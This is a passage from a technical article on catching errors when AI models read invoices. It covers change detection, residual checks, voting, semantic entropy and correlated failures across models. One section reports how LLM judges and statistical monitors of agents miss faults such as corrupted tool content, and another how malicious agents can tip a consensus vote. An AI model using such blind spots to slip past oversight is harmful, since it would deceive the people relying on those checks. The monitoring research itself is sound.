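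The method still needs a baseline, which comes from the calibration set. This set must predate the change and be independent of the monitored items, which must also be independent of each other. The gambler must not use the set to choose the function. Strictly, the guarantee holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, though Zhou and colleagues found that 30 items were enough in their experiments. A company with 10,000 invoices a day would want a much longer interval than 200, and small errors in the baseline then matter more. If the true share of handwritten invoices is 25% but the calibration set shows 20%, the gambler makes a small steady profit although nothing has changed.

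Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on restaurant reviews, photographs of birds, and clinical notes drafted by an AI system at the University of California, San Francisco. The clinical data covered the 60 days before and after a known model update and included the clinicians' edits. At the same false alarm level, the adaptive detectors detected the update substantially sooner than detectors with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to generate yes-or-no questions about the notes, which helped explain the alarm. After the update, clinicians less often had to restructure a draft or remove unnecessary content. The alarm was correct even though the update had improved the notes, because a change detector measures difference from the past. A person still has to decide whether the difference is a fault.

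Betting would not solve the problem for Şenol's conversations, because a conversation that gets worse from its first turn has no earlier items to calibrate on, and its turns depend on one another. The method is better suited to a stream of separate documents, such as a company's invoices before and after a model update.

### Alarms for the payment system

For a single invoice, the company mostly needs limits on individual residuals, because CUSUM accumulates deviations over several observations and a misread total appears only once. The limit for order − net, for example, has to allow for partial deliveries and should depend on the size of the payment.

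CUSUM is useful for faults that affect many invoices from a particular day, such as a serving bug. The company can count how many invoices in each batch of 100 fail a check. If the usual number is 3 and it wants to detect a rise to 6, Bourazas's formula for counts gives $k = 4.3$:

$$S \leftarrow \max(0,\; S + \text{failed checks in the batch} - 4.3)$$

In a normal period, each batch lowers the sum by 1.3 on average until the sum reaches zero. After the change, each batch raises it by about 1.7. The company can set the threshold by replaying batches from past months and counting the false alarms. With 100 batches a day, the company would probably notice the rise within hours, but it would take longer to notice a fault that at first affects fewer than 1% of requests, as Anthropic's misrouting did in August 2025. The count would also rise if a large new supplier sold goods taxed at 5%.

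## Finding which source is wrong

When net + tax − total gives a residual of −60, the company knows that the figures on an invoice disagree, but not which one to correct. Engineers isolate the wrong source either by looking at which relations fail or by comparing several readings of the same quantity.

### Isolation by residual pattern

Each reading appears in only some of the relations, so an error in it disturbs only those. If a single figure on the invoice is too high by $e$, the residuals are:

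| Wrong reading | Relation 1: net + tax − total | Relation 2: tax − 0.2 × net | Relation 3: order − net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $-e$ | 0 | 0 |
| Tax | $e$ | $e$ | 0 |
| Net | $e$ | $-0.2e$ | $-e$ |
| Order | 0 | 0 | $e$ |

A wrong total makes only relation 1 fail, a wrong tax makes 1 and 2 fail, a wrong net makes all three fail, and a wrong order makes only 3 fail. The four patterns differ, so the program can identify any single wrong figure and correct it. For example, if only relation 1 fails, with a residual of −60, the total is 60 too high.

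The rows of this table are the columns of the matrix $V$ that produced the residuals. Two faults are distinguishable if neither fault's column is a multiple of the other's. Suppose the company can't rely on the 20% rate and drops relation 2. A total that is 60 too high and a tax that is 60 too low then both give −60 in relation 1 and zero in relation 3. The program can still detect the error, but it can't determine which of the two figures is wrong.

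The sizes of the residuals matter as well as the pattern. Suppose the model reads the net amount as 1,050, which gives residuals of 50, −10 and −50. If the company tolerates differences of up to 100 from the order, relation 3 raises no alarm, and the alarms from relations 1 and 2 match the pattern for a wrong tax. But a wrong tax would change the first two residuals by the same amount. Here the second is −0.2 times the first, which suggests that the net amount is wrong.

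Some patterns of failure can't be explained by a single wrong reading. If only relation 2 fails, as with goods taxed at 5%, the relation most likely doesn't apply to this invoice. A partial delivery is harder to recognize because only relation 3 fails, just as it would if the purchase order were wrong.

### A pattern that points to the wrong source

Suppose the model takes its figures from the wrong page and returns a net amount of 1,100, tax of 220 and a total of 1,320. The purchase order has the correct net amount, 1,000. Relations 1 and 2 hold, and relation 3 gives −100. According to the table, the purchase order is 100 too low. A program that made this correction automatically would overwrite the only right figure and pay 1,320.

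One wrong figure in the order or three wrong figures from the invoice would explain these residuals equally well. Engineers usually prefer the explanation with the fewest faults, which is sensible for separate instruments. If each of three instruments is faulty 1% of the time, all three are faulty together in about one in a million readings, and their errors would also have to match.

A model that reads the wrong page makes all three errors at once, so the company should compare how likely each failure is instead of counting wrong figures. If the model picks the wrong page for 1% of invoices and 0.1% of purchase orders contain a mistake, the model is ten times as likely to be the cause.

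The simplest remedy is to treat all figures from one reply as a single source. The company then has two sources, the model's reading and the purchase order, and can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong. The quantities in a warehouse record of the goods received, multiplied by the agreed prices, would provide a third source. If this total matches the purchase order's 1,000, the error is probably in the model's reading.

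### Voting

When several sources report the same quantity, the program can take a vote. As with the thermometers, two sources allow detection and three allow isolation, provided that most of them are right. The usual rules differ in what they do when the sources disagree:

- A majority rule accepts the value that more than half of the sources report. It works for amounts, account numbers and names, but sometimes gives no result.
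- A median rule takes the middle value. It suits measurements that differ slightly even when all is well. For readings of 1,200, 1,200 and 12,000, the median is 1,200, whereas the average is 4,800. But it returns a value even if all three readings are wrong, and the median of three account numbers is meaningless.
- A $k$-of-$n$ rule accepts a value only if at least $k$ of $n$ sources report it, and otherwise raises an alarm.

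Suppose that each source is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of three are wrong is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%.$$

The same calculation for other rules gives:

| Rule | Right value accepted | Wrong value accepted, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 95% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 85.7% | 0.01% |
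| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 97.7% | 0.003% |

The last column assumes that wrong sources always agree with each other, as they must on a yes-or-no question. But two models that misread an amount may well return different wrong values, and then a 2-of-3 rule raises an alarm instead of accepting an error. Requiring all three sources to agree makes a wrong payment very unlikely but stops one payment in seven.

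All of these figures assume that the sources make errors independently. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes how a shared bias can lead many agents to the same wrong answer. If all three sources misread 1% of invoices in the same way, the 2-of-3 rule accepts wrong values for at least 1% of invoices, even if the formula gives a lower rate.

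### Agreement between free-text answers

A program can count votes only if it can identify matching answers. For amounts it compares numbers, and for company names it may need a list of variants such as "Ltd" and "Limited". *RTLC* (2026), a paper on using models as judges, points out that majority voting is well defined only when the answers come from a small set of labels. Longer answers require a judgement about whether two texts mean the same thing, and that judgement can also be wrong.

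Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, measured how hard this is. Ten agents, two of them acting maliciously, judged whether evidence supported a claim about the climate, refuted it or was insufficient. Each agent returned a verdict and a written rationale. The protocol then measured how far apart the responses were using a sentence encoder, a network that maps texts with similar meanings to similar directions in space. It certified agreement in meaning only if at least five responses with the same verdict were within 0.65 radians of a common centre.

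The honest agents differed too much for this to work well. In a pilot with ten claims, the median honest response was 0.53 radians from the centre of the group, and a tenth were more than 0.99 radians away. Responses with the same verdict but deliberately corrupted reasoning were typically 0.58 to 0.85 radians from that centre. Any limit wide enough to keep 90% of the honest responses would also accept most of the corrupted ones. In a larger test with 50 claims, counting shared words separated honest from corrupted responses better than the encoder did, with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98 compared with 0.62 to 0.74.

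Changing the format of the answers helped more than changing the comparison. Xu and colleagues had agents answer in three formats, on eight claims:

| Format | Median distance between honest answers and their centre | Distance exceeded by 10% of honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Fixed fields, no prose | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| At most six words | 0.02 | 0.44 |

Most honest six-word answers were nearly identical, so a program could compare them as strings. A minority still differed noticeably, and eight claims are too few for precise estimates. Even so, the result supports asking the invoice model for separate fields rather than a paragraph containing the figures.

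Close agreement in meaning between rationales was also a poor predictor of whether a verdict was right. Xu and colleagues tried to predict whether a verdict matched the one most honest agents gave. The winning verdict's lead in votes predicted this moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 in one test condition and 0.63 in another. The similarity of the rationales had AUROCs of 0.42 and 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. With only 50 claims, the exact values are uncertain, but they give no reason to trust a verdict more because its rationales are similar.

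The size of the lead should therefore have its own threshold. In one round, the two malicious agents turned a 5–3 vote into a 5–5 tie, and a fixed order for breaking ties chose the wrong verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote prevented this and reduced the share of rounds with an accepted verdict only from 90% to 88%. Requiring a lead of three, which is more than the number of malicious agents, guarantees that the accepted verdict is the most common one among the honest agents, but it reduced the share to 72%.

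### Asking one model several times

The cheapest way to get several votes is to ask one model the same question repeatedly. Self-consistency takes the most common answer. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary. A program samples several answers at a high temperature, groups those that mean the same, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all the answers mean the same, $H$ is zero. To form the groups, the program uses a smaller model that estimates whether one text implies another.

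This is replication with a single instrument, so it reveals random variation but not a stable bias. Suppose the company asks the model ten times for a total whose true value is 1,200:

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 every time | 0 | Right |
| 12,000 every time | 0 | Wrong |
| 1,200 eight times, 12,000 twice | 0.50 | Right |
| 12,000 eight times, 1,200 twice | 0.50 | Wrong |

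The entropy is the same for right and wrong answers in each pair. It is still somewhat useful in practice because models tend to vary more on questions they get wrong, but it is less useful when more of the errors are stable.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, asked 16 open models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent ways, for example with the options in a different order. They counted an answer as consistent if the model usually kept it. Overall accuracy hardly changed between versions, but individual answers changed. On a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time on every version, yet it changed its answer to about 60% of the questions.

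They then tested whether the averages of four common hallucination detection scores differed between correct and incorrect answers, and between consistent and inconsistent ones. Of the 12 combinations of score and dataset, 11 showed a significant difference by consistency, but only six showed one by correctness. On TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, where the models' errors were mostly stable, none of the four scores differed significantly by correctness. On the medical questions, where many errors were random, three of the four did.

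Ganesh and colleagues conclude that the detectors measure consistency, not correctness. That fairly describes the trend, though the six significant results show that the scores carry some information about correctness. The test compares averages, so it doesn't show how many individual errors a detector would catch. The models are old, and the test didn't include more recent detectors.

Better formulas for predicting errors from the agreement between a model's repeated answers are unlikely to solve the problem. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to find the best way of making this prediction, and the best existing formulas performed almost as well. Adding answers from a second model improved the predictions, often even when the second model was the weaker one.

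To save money, Xue and colleagues call the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately. If they agree strongly, the program accepts the answer immediately. This is reasonable when most errors are random. But if the first model misreads the invoice amount as 12,000 every time, its answers agree perfectly and the program never calls the second model. For large payments, the company should consult the second model even when the first one is consistent.

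Changing the input may also reveal a stable error. The company could crop the page differently or scan it at a higher resolution, rather than giving the model the same image again. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Even if they all agree, the model may have misunderstood which figure the company wants.

A majority vote discards the right answer when only a minority of attempts reach it. *RTLC* describes a model that reaches a wrong answer in seven of ten attempts and the right one in three. Its alternative is to show all the attempts to the same model and ask it to criticize them and write a final answer. The critic and the majority disagreed on 24 items of a test for model judges, and the critic was right on 18 of them. This can help when a wrong answer has a visible flaw in its reasoning, but a misread digit leaves no such flaw.

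### A million steps without an error

The best evidence for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves has practically no chance of completing it unaided.

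Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate task. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The program kept asking until one answer had $k$ more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

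$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

Raising the probability of getting one step right to the power of the number of steps gives the probability of completing the whole task. With an error rate of one in 1,000, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and their system solved the puzzle without an error.

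Before counting the answers, the program also discarded any longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because the error rate rose to about 10% beyond roughly 700. It also discarded badly formatted answers instead of repairing them, and positions in which any of the 20 disks was missing or repeated. This last check is a consistency relation like those for the invoice. Discarding such answers barely changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

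One step needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and moved disk 13 onto disk 2. These answers agreed on the move but described the resulting position differently, which split their votes. The right answer won, but a few lines of code comparing the two disks would have rejected the illegal move without any voting.

Several features of the task made the result possible:

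- The strategy was in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out.
- Each step had exactly one right answer, which a program could compare character by character.
- The position contained everything the model needed, so earlier mistakes in reasoning could not affect later steps.
- The error rate was low and did not rise with the number of disks.
- Few errors were stable. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times. If the same steps had always failed, an error rate of about one in 1,000 would have produced about ten.

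*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that errors on a variant of the puzzle were consistent with small random errors building up.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, show what happens when some errors are stable. They applied the same voting rule to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places on a line. The puzzle takes only 255 moves for $n = 15$. Most steps were easy, but GPT-5.2 got a few wrong more than half the time. With a lead of three votes, it completed every run for $n = 14$, none for $n = 15$ and 96% for $n = 16$. The result depends much more on whether the solution contains a step that the model consistently gets wrong than on the number of steps.

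If the model gives one wrong answer to a step more often than the right one, taking more votes makes the right answer less likely to win. For example, if the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the right answer has a 23% chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than a 2% chance when it needs a lead of ten.

To fix this, Pushkin and Abbé also ask for several future moves. When single-step answers disagree, their program has the model continue for eight moves from both the current position and the one before it, then chooses the move by a vote among these continuations. This raised GPT-5.2's success for $n = 15$ from zero to 100%. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, so continuing gives the model a way to check the move. If all the single-step answers agree, the program accepts them at once, even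 if they are wrong.

Reading an invoice has some of the features that helped on the Tower of Hanoi, since each field has one right value and the page contains everything the model needs. But a smudged total is like a hard step in Checkers Jumping, because the model may misread it on most attempts. The company can't know in advance which invoices will cause this problem, and it can't estimate the error rate from steps with known answers as easily as Meyerson and colleagues could.

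### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

A run of an agent system may contain dozens of steps by several agents, with few relations between the steps. Researchers therefore usually give the record of a failed run to another model and ask it which agent and step caused the failure. Dubey cites a 2025 result for this task, with 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent and 14.2% in identifying the step.

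Newer models do better but are still unreliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on Who&When, a benchmark of agent runs in which people have marked the earliest decisive mistake. The short runs average nine steps and the long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
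|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Even the best model found the faulty step in only about half of the short runs and 39% of the long ones. The percentages fit a test set of 63 short and 28 long runs, so 39% is 11 runs, and the differences between models on long runs may be due to chance. Naming the agent at fault is easier because one agent often takes many of the steps, but it is less useful because an engineer who wants to restart a run needs to know which step to restart from.

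Zheng and colleagues also studied seven smaller open models by training a simple linear classifier to recognize the faulty step from a model's internal activity. For Qwen 2.5 7B on short runs, the classifier found the right step 48% of the time, while asking the model directly found it at most 14% of the time. They conclude that the models contain information about the fault that doesn't appear in their answers. This is plausible, but the classifier, unlike the model, was trained on labelled failures. It may have learned regularities of the benchmark, such as where in a run the marked mistakes tend to be.

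Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. In Wang and colleagues' study, Claude and the human annotators often chose different steps in the same run, and both choices could be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of problem with a benchmark that combines several perspectives on each failure and also requires the reason and what the agent should have done. Tests can also be easier than real use if they reveal the correct answer to the task. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds the answer by default because companies often don't have it.

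Checks on individual steps avoid much of this problem, because the alarm itself shows where the fault is. Dubey's check on the form of tool results missed more than half of the corrupted content, but in 215 of the 218 faulty runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault. A payment agent can make such checks possible by recording the source of every figure. If the record shows that the total came from page 2 and the order number from page 1, a program can find the inconsistency without asking a model to reconstruct the run.

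### Faults that a judge or a monitor misses

A company can also run several different checks on the same agent and compare their alarms. Dubey measured two on the same set of runs, the learned statistical monitor and a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the agent's steps). The judge caught 55% of failures overall and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. The test used 161 prompts, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 65%.

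The judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those in which Dubey had corrupted the content reaching the agent. The monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in this set, though it caught far fewer wrong documents and garbled results in most other sets. The difference is still plausible, because a judge can compare what an agent is doing with what it was asked to do but has no independent information about what a tool should have returned. The monitor responds to unusual behaviour and text, whether or not the text makes sense to a reader.

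Voting is the wrong way to combine such checks because it assumes that every source can observe the same quantity, and these two respond to different faults. A 2-of-2 rule would suppress most alarms about corrupted content, since the judge rarely raises one. It is better to act on an alarm from either check, though the company then has to accept the false alarms of both.

Dubey also simulated an arrangement in which the monitor triggers calls to the judge. With a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures, this kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would provide. With the measured judge, it kept 43% and used only 6% of the calls. The arrangement detects a fault only if the monitor triggers a call and the judge then recognizes the fault.

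The combination of alarms can still help a clerk decide where to look. If only the judge raises an alarm, the agent may be working on the wrong task. If only the recalculated total differs, the agent probably made an arithmetic error. This resembles the pattern table for the invoice, but the absence of an alarm means much less here. The invoice relation holds whenever net + tax − total is zero, whereas the judge misses four out of five corrupted documents, so the clerk learns almost nothing when it raises no alarm.

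## Measuring how often different models are wrong together

A 2-of-3 vote protects against one wrong source. If two sources fail for the same reason and report the same wrong value, they outvote the third. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### Two frozen sensors out of three

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors measuring the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The wing stalls if this angle becomes too steep, so the flight computers use the sensors to prevent stalls.

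David and Sartorius (2011), investigators at the BEA, the French authority that led the inquiry, write in *Hands across the sea* that workers had rinsed the aircraft with water three days before the flight without covering the sensors. Water got into two of them, froze during the flight and stopped both at identical values. The BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation* adds that both stayed at those values until the end of the flight.

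The crew then slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate its stall protection. They waited for it to activate, but the two frozen sensors had disabled it and corrupted the speed markings on the pilots' displays. The third sensor still worked, and the stall warning sounded at about the right angle. The captain reacted to the warning but lost control as the nose pitched up. Other factors also contributed, including the crew's lack of training for such a flight. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the crew did not know about the ice.

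David and Sartorius attribute the loss of protection to the two identical values. They do not say that the computers rejected the third sensor, and its reading evidently still reached the stall warning. The role of voting is clearer in an incident on an Airbus A321, which descended without a command from its pilots and later landed safely. According to the security company Pen Test Partners, the A321 also has three of these sensors and uses a vote to discount a faulty one. The fault message on that flight was for sensor 3, but technicians on the ground suspected that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen.

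Comparing the A320's first two sensors would not have revealed a fault, because their readings were the same. Checking each sensor over time might have revealed one, because a working sensor would have moved as the aircraft slowed down.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers often allow for common causes with a number called the beta factor, $\beta$. It is the share of each source's errors that come from a cause affecting all the sources at once. If each source is wrong with probability $p$, a shared cause makes them all wrong with probability $\beta p$, and each is also wrong on its own with probability $(1-\beta)p$. A 2-of-3 vote then accepts a wrong value with a probability of about

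$$\beta p + 3\left[(1-\beta)p\right]^2.$$

With 5% errors, a fifth of them shared, this is 1% + 0.5% = 1.5%. If half are shared, it is 2.5% + 0.2% = 2.7%. The same calculation for other rules, again assuming that wrong sources agree with each other, gives:

| Rule | Independent errors | A fifth shared | Half shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 2.5% |
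| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

No rule can bring the error rate below $\beta p$, however many sources the company adds. When a fifth of the errors are shared, going from three sources to five lowers the error rate by less than half a percentage point.

The method is deliberately crude. It assumes that a common cause affects every source, but the ice on the A320 affected only two out of three. It also assumes that the common cause occurs at random. For language models, the cause is usually something about the document, so a different calculation is more useful.

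### Why programs written separately fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote among their outputs. The very high reliability expected of this method depends on the programs failing independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Working separately, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if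 their failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written program fails on input $x$. If two teams work without any contact, both programs fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \left(E[\theta]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

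The first term is the joint failure rate we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. The teams are independent here, so the extra joint failures come entirely from differences in difficulty between inputs.

Suppose 10% of a company's invoices are handwritten, and each model misreads 32% of those but only 2% of the rest. The average error rate is 5%, so if errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 0.25% of invoices. The variance of the error rate between the two kinds of invoice is $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.3^2 = 0.81\%$, and adding it gives the true figure of 1.06%, about four times as high.

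Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs written in different ways. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, point out that such programs can even do better than independent ones. If the two methods have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the variance becomes a covariance:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

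The covariance is negative when one method does well where the other does badly. Suppose a second reader misreads 2% of handwritten invoices and 5.3% of the others. Its average error rate is also 5%, but the two readers are wrong together on only 0.16% of invoices.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of programmers. They asked 23 models, running in five agent systems, to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Those programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and a program failed an input if any of its 241 output bits was wrong.

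If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429. This comparison understates the dependence, because one program failed on 10,469 inputs and is the main reason the expected number is so high. Among the 13 Pascal programs, the expected number of shared failures was 2.7 and the actual number was 419.

Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs with a majority vote:

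| | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

The main shared bug was in geometry. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent systems. It also affected few enough inputs to get past the acceptance tests, since a bug that affects 419 inputs in a million has only an 8% chance of showing up in 200 tests.

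The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. If they do, any group with at least two of those 18 also fails on those inputs. That would affect 31% of all groups, compared with 38% of single programs, so voting did little to reduce failures from the shared bug. Most of the improvement in the average came from outvoting the one very bad program, which accounts for 218 of the 387 failures.

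The 429 shared failures mean that an engineer can't multiply the programs' failure rates to show that a vote is safe. The lower average means that a vote is still worth having, because it removes mistakes that only one program makes. Similarly, a company that uses a vote among models to read an invoice should expect protection against one model's occasional mistake, but little against a misreading that many models share.

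Some of the other failures occurred because the specification didn't say how to measure an angle. The two possible methods are mathematically equivalent but give different results very close to a threshold. Similarly, with the invoice that has two defensible totals, several models can choose the same one and all be wrong by the company's standard. Almeida and colleagues cite a later experiment with human programmers in which stable specifications, better training and a cleaner development process greatly reduced shared failures.

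Results from one specification may not generalize. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They compared how much voting improved reliability with how much it would have if the programs had failed independently. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the gain expected under independence, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model had written all the programs in a group, the figure fell below 30%. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any error from 88% to 91%. The choice of models affected the benefit much more than the programming language or prompt style did.

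### Shared errors in model answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of models' answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

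Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. After allowing for such similarities, Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers. One reason may be that accurate models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since two models that are both right would then count as sharing a mistake.

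Shared errors also distort measurements. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, because shared errors counted as correct. A company that estimates its invoice model's error rate by comparing the model's answers with a second model's will have the same problem.

A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

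Majority voting beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so a company that didn't know which model was best would have gained from it. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. But shared errors removed most of the possible gain, since a vote among 15 models with 75% accuracy and independent errors would have reached about 98%.

Of the five questions that every model got wrong, one depended on a government resolution that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", which models tend not to select. When every model fails, the company should check the question as well as the models.

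### Nine judges and two effective votes

A common way to express the loss from shared errors is the effective number of votes. If $n$ voters make errors with an average pairwise correlation of $\bar\rho$, this number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

The average of $n$ correlated votes varies as much as the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent ones. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\rho$.

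*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which gives the nine models 2.18 effective votes. Five models already give 1.96, and no number of similar models would give more than about 2.6.

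| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right only 91% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's errors with a standard statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one whose judges make independent errors.

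Kohli also tested whether item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about each item, explained the gap, and found that it explained only about 7%. This doesn't contradict Eckhardt and Lee, because an item can be hard for models without being hard for people. But it means a company can't reliably predict shared errors by asking clerks which invoices look difficult. The test also exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a third of the items came from those with the most human disagreement, where the minority answer may be defensible.

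A panel can be useful even when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges. The panel amounted to about 2.6 effective votes but outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel.

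### The all-wrong rate

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of models behave. Chen (2026) argues in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for many purposes the more important number is the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model in a set is wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or any other method, can't be right on those questions, so if the all-wrong rate is 5%, the system's accuracy is at most 95%.

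The average pairwise correlation doesn't determine this rate. Take three models that each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, with every pair sharing 4 of its errors. The correlation is 0.33 for each pair, but the errors can still overlap in different ways:

| | Same 4 questions shared by all | 4 different questions for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per model | 10 | 10 |
| Errors shared by each pair | 4 | 4 |
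| All three wrong | 4 | 0 |
| At least two wrong | 4 | 12 |

Any statistic calculated from pairs of models is the same in both columns, but the all-wrong rate is 4% in the first and 0% in the second. In the last row, if wrong models give the same wrong answer, a majority vote fails on 4 questions in the first case and on 12 in the second, more than a single model would get wrong. A low all-wrong rate only means that at least one model usually gives the right answer, and the company still needs a way to pick it.

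Chen measured the all-wrong rate for 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems that required a written answer, every model failed on 17, or 5.2%. The best single model was right on 83.6%, and choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have reached 94.8%. Chen also predicted the all-wrong rate from the pairwise correlations, using a standard statistical model of dependent errors, and got 2.1%, less than half the observed rate. In random subsets of the models, the prediction was accurate for pairs and became less accurate as the number of models grew.

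Chen's explanation has the same form as the beta factor. Suppose every model fails together on a share $s$ of questions, and on the rest each fails independently with probability $q$. The all-wrong rate for $m$ models is then

$$s + (1-s)\,q^m.$$

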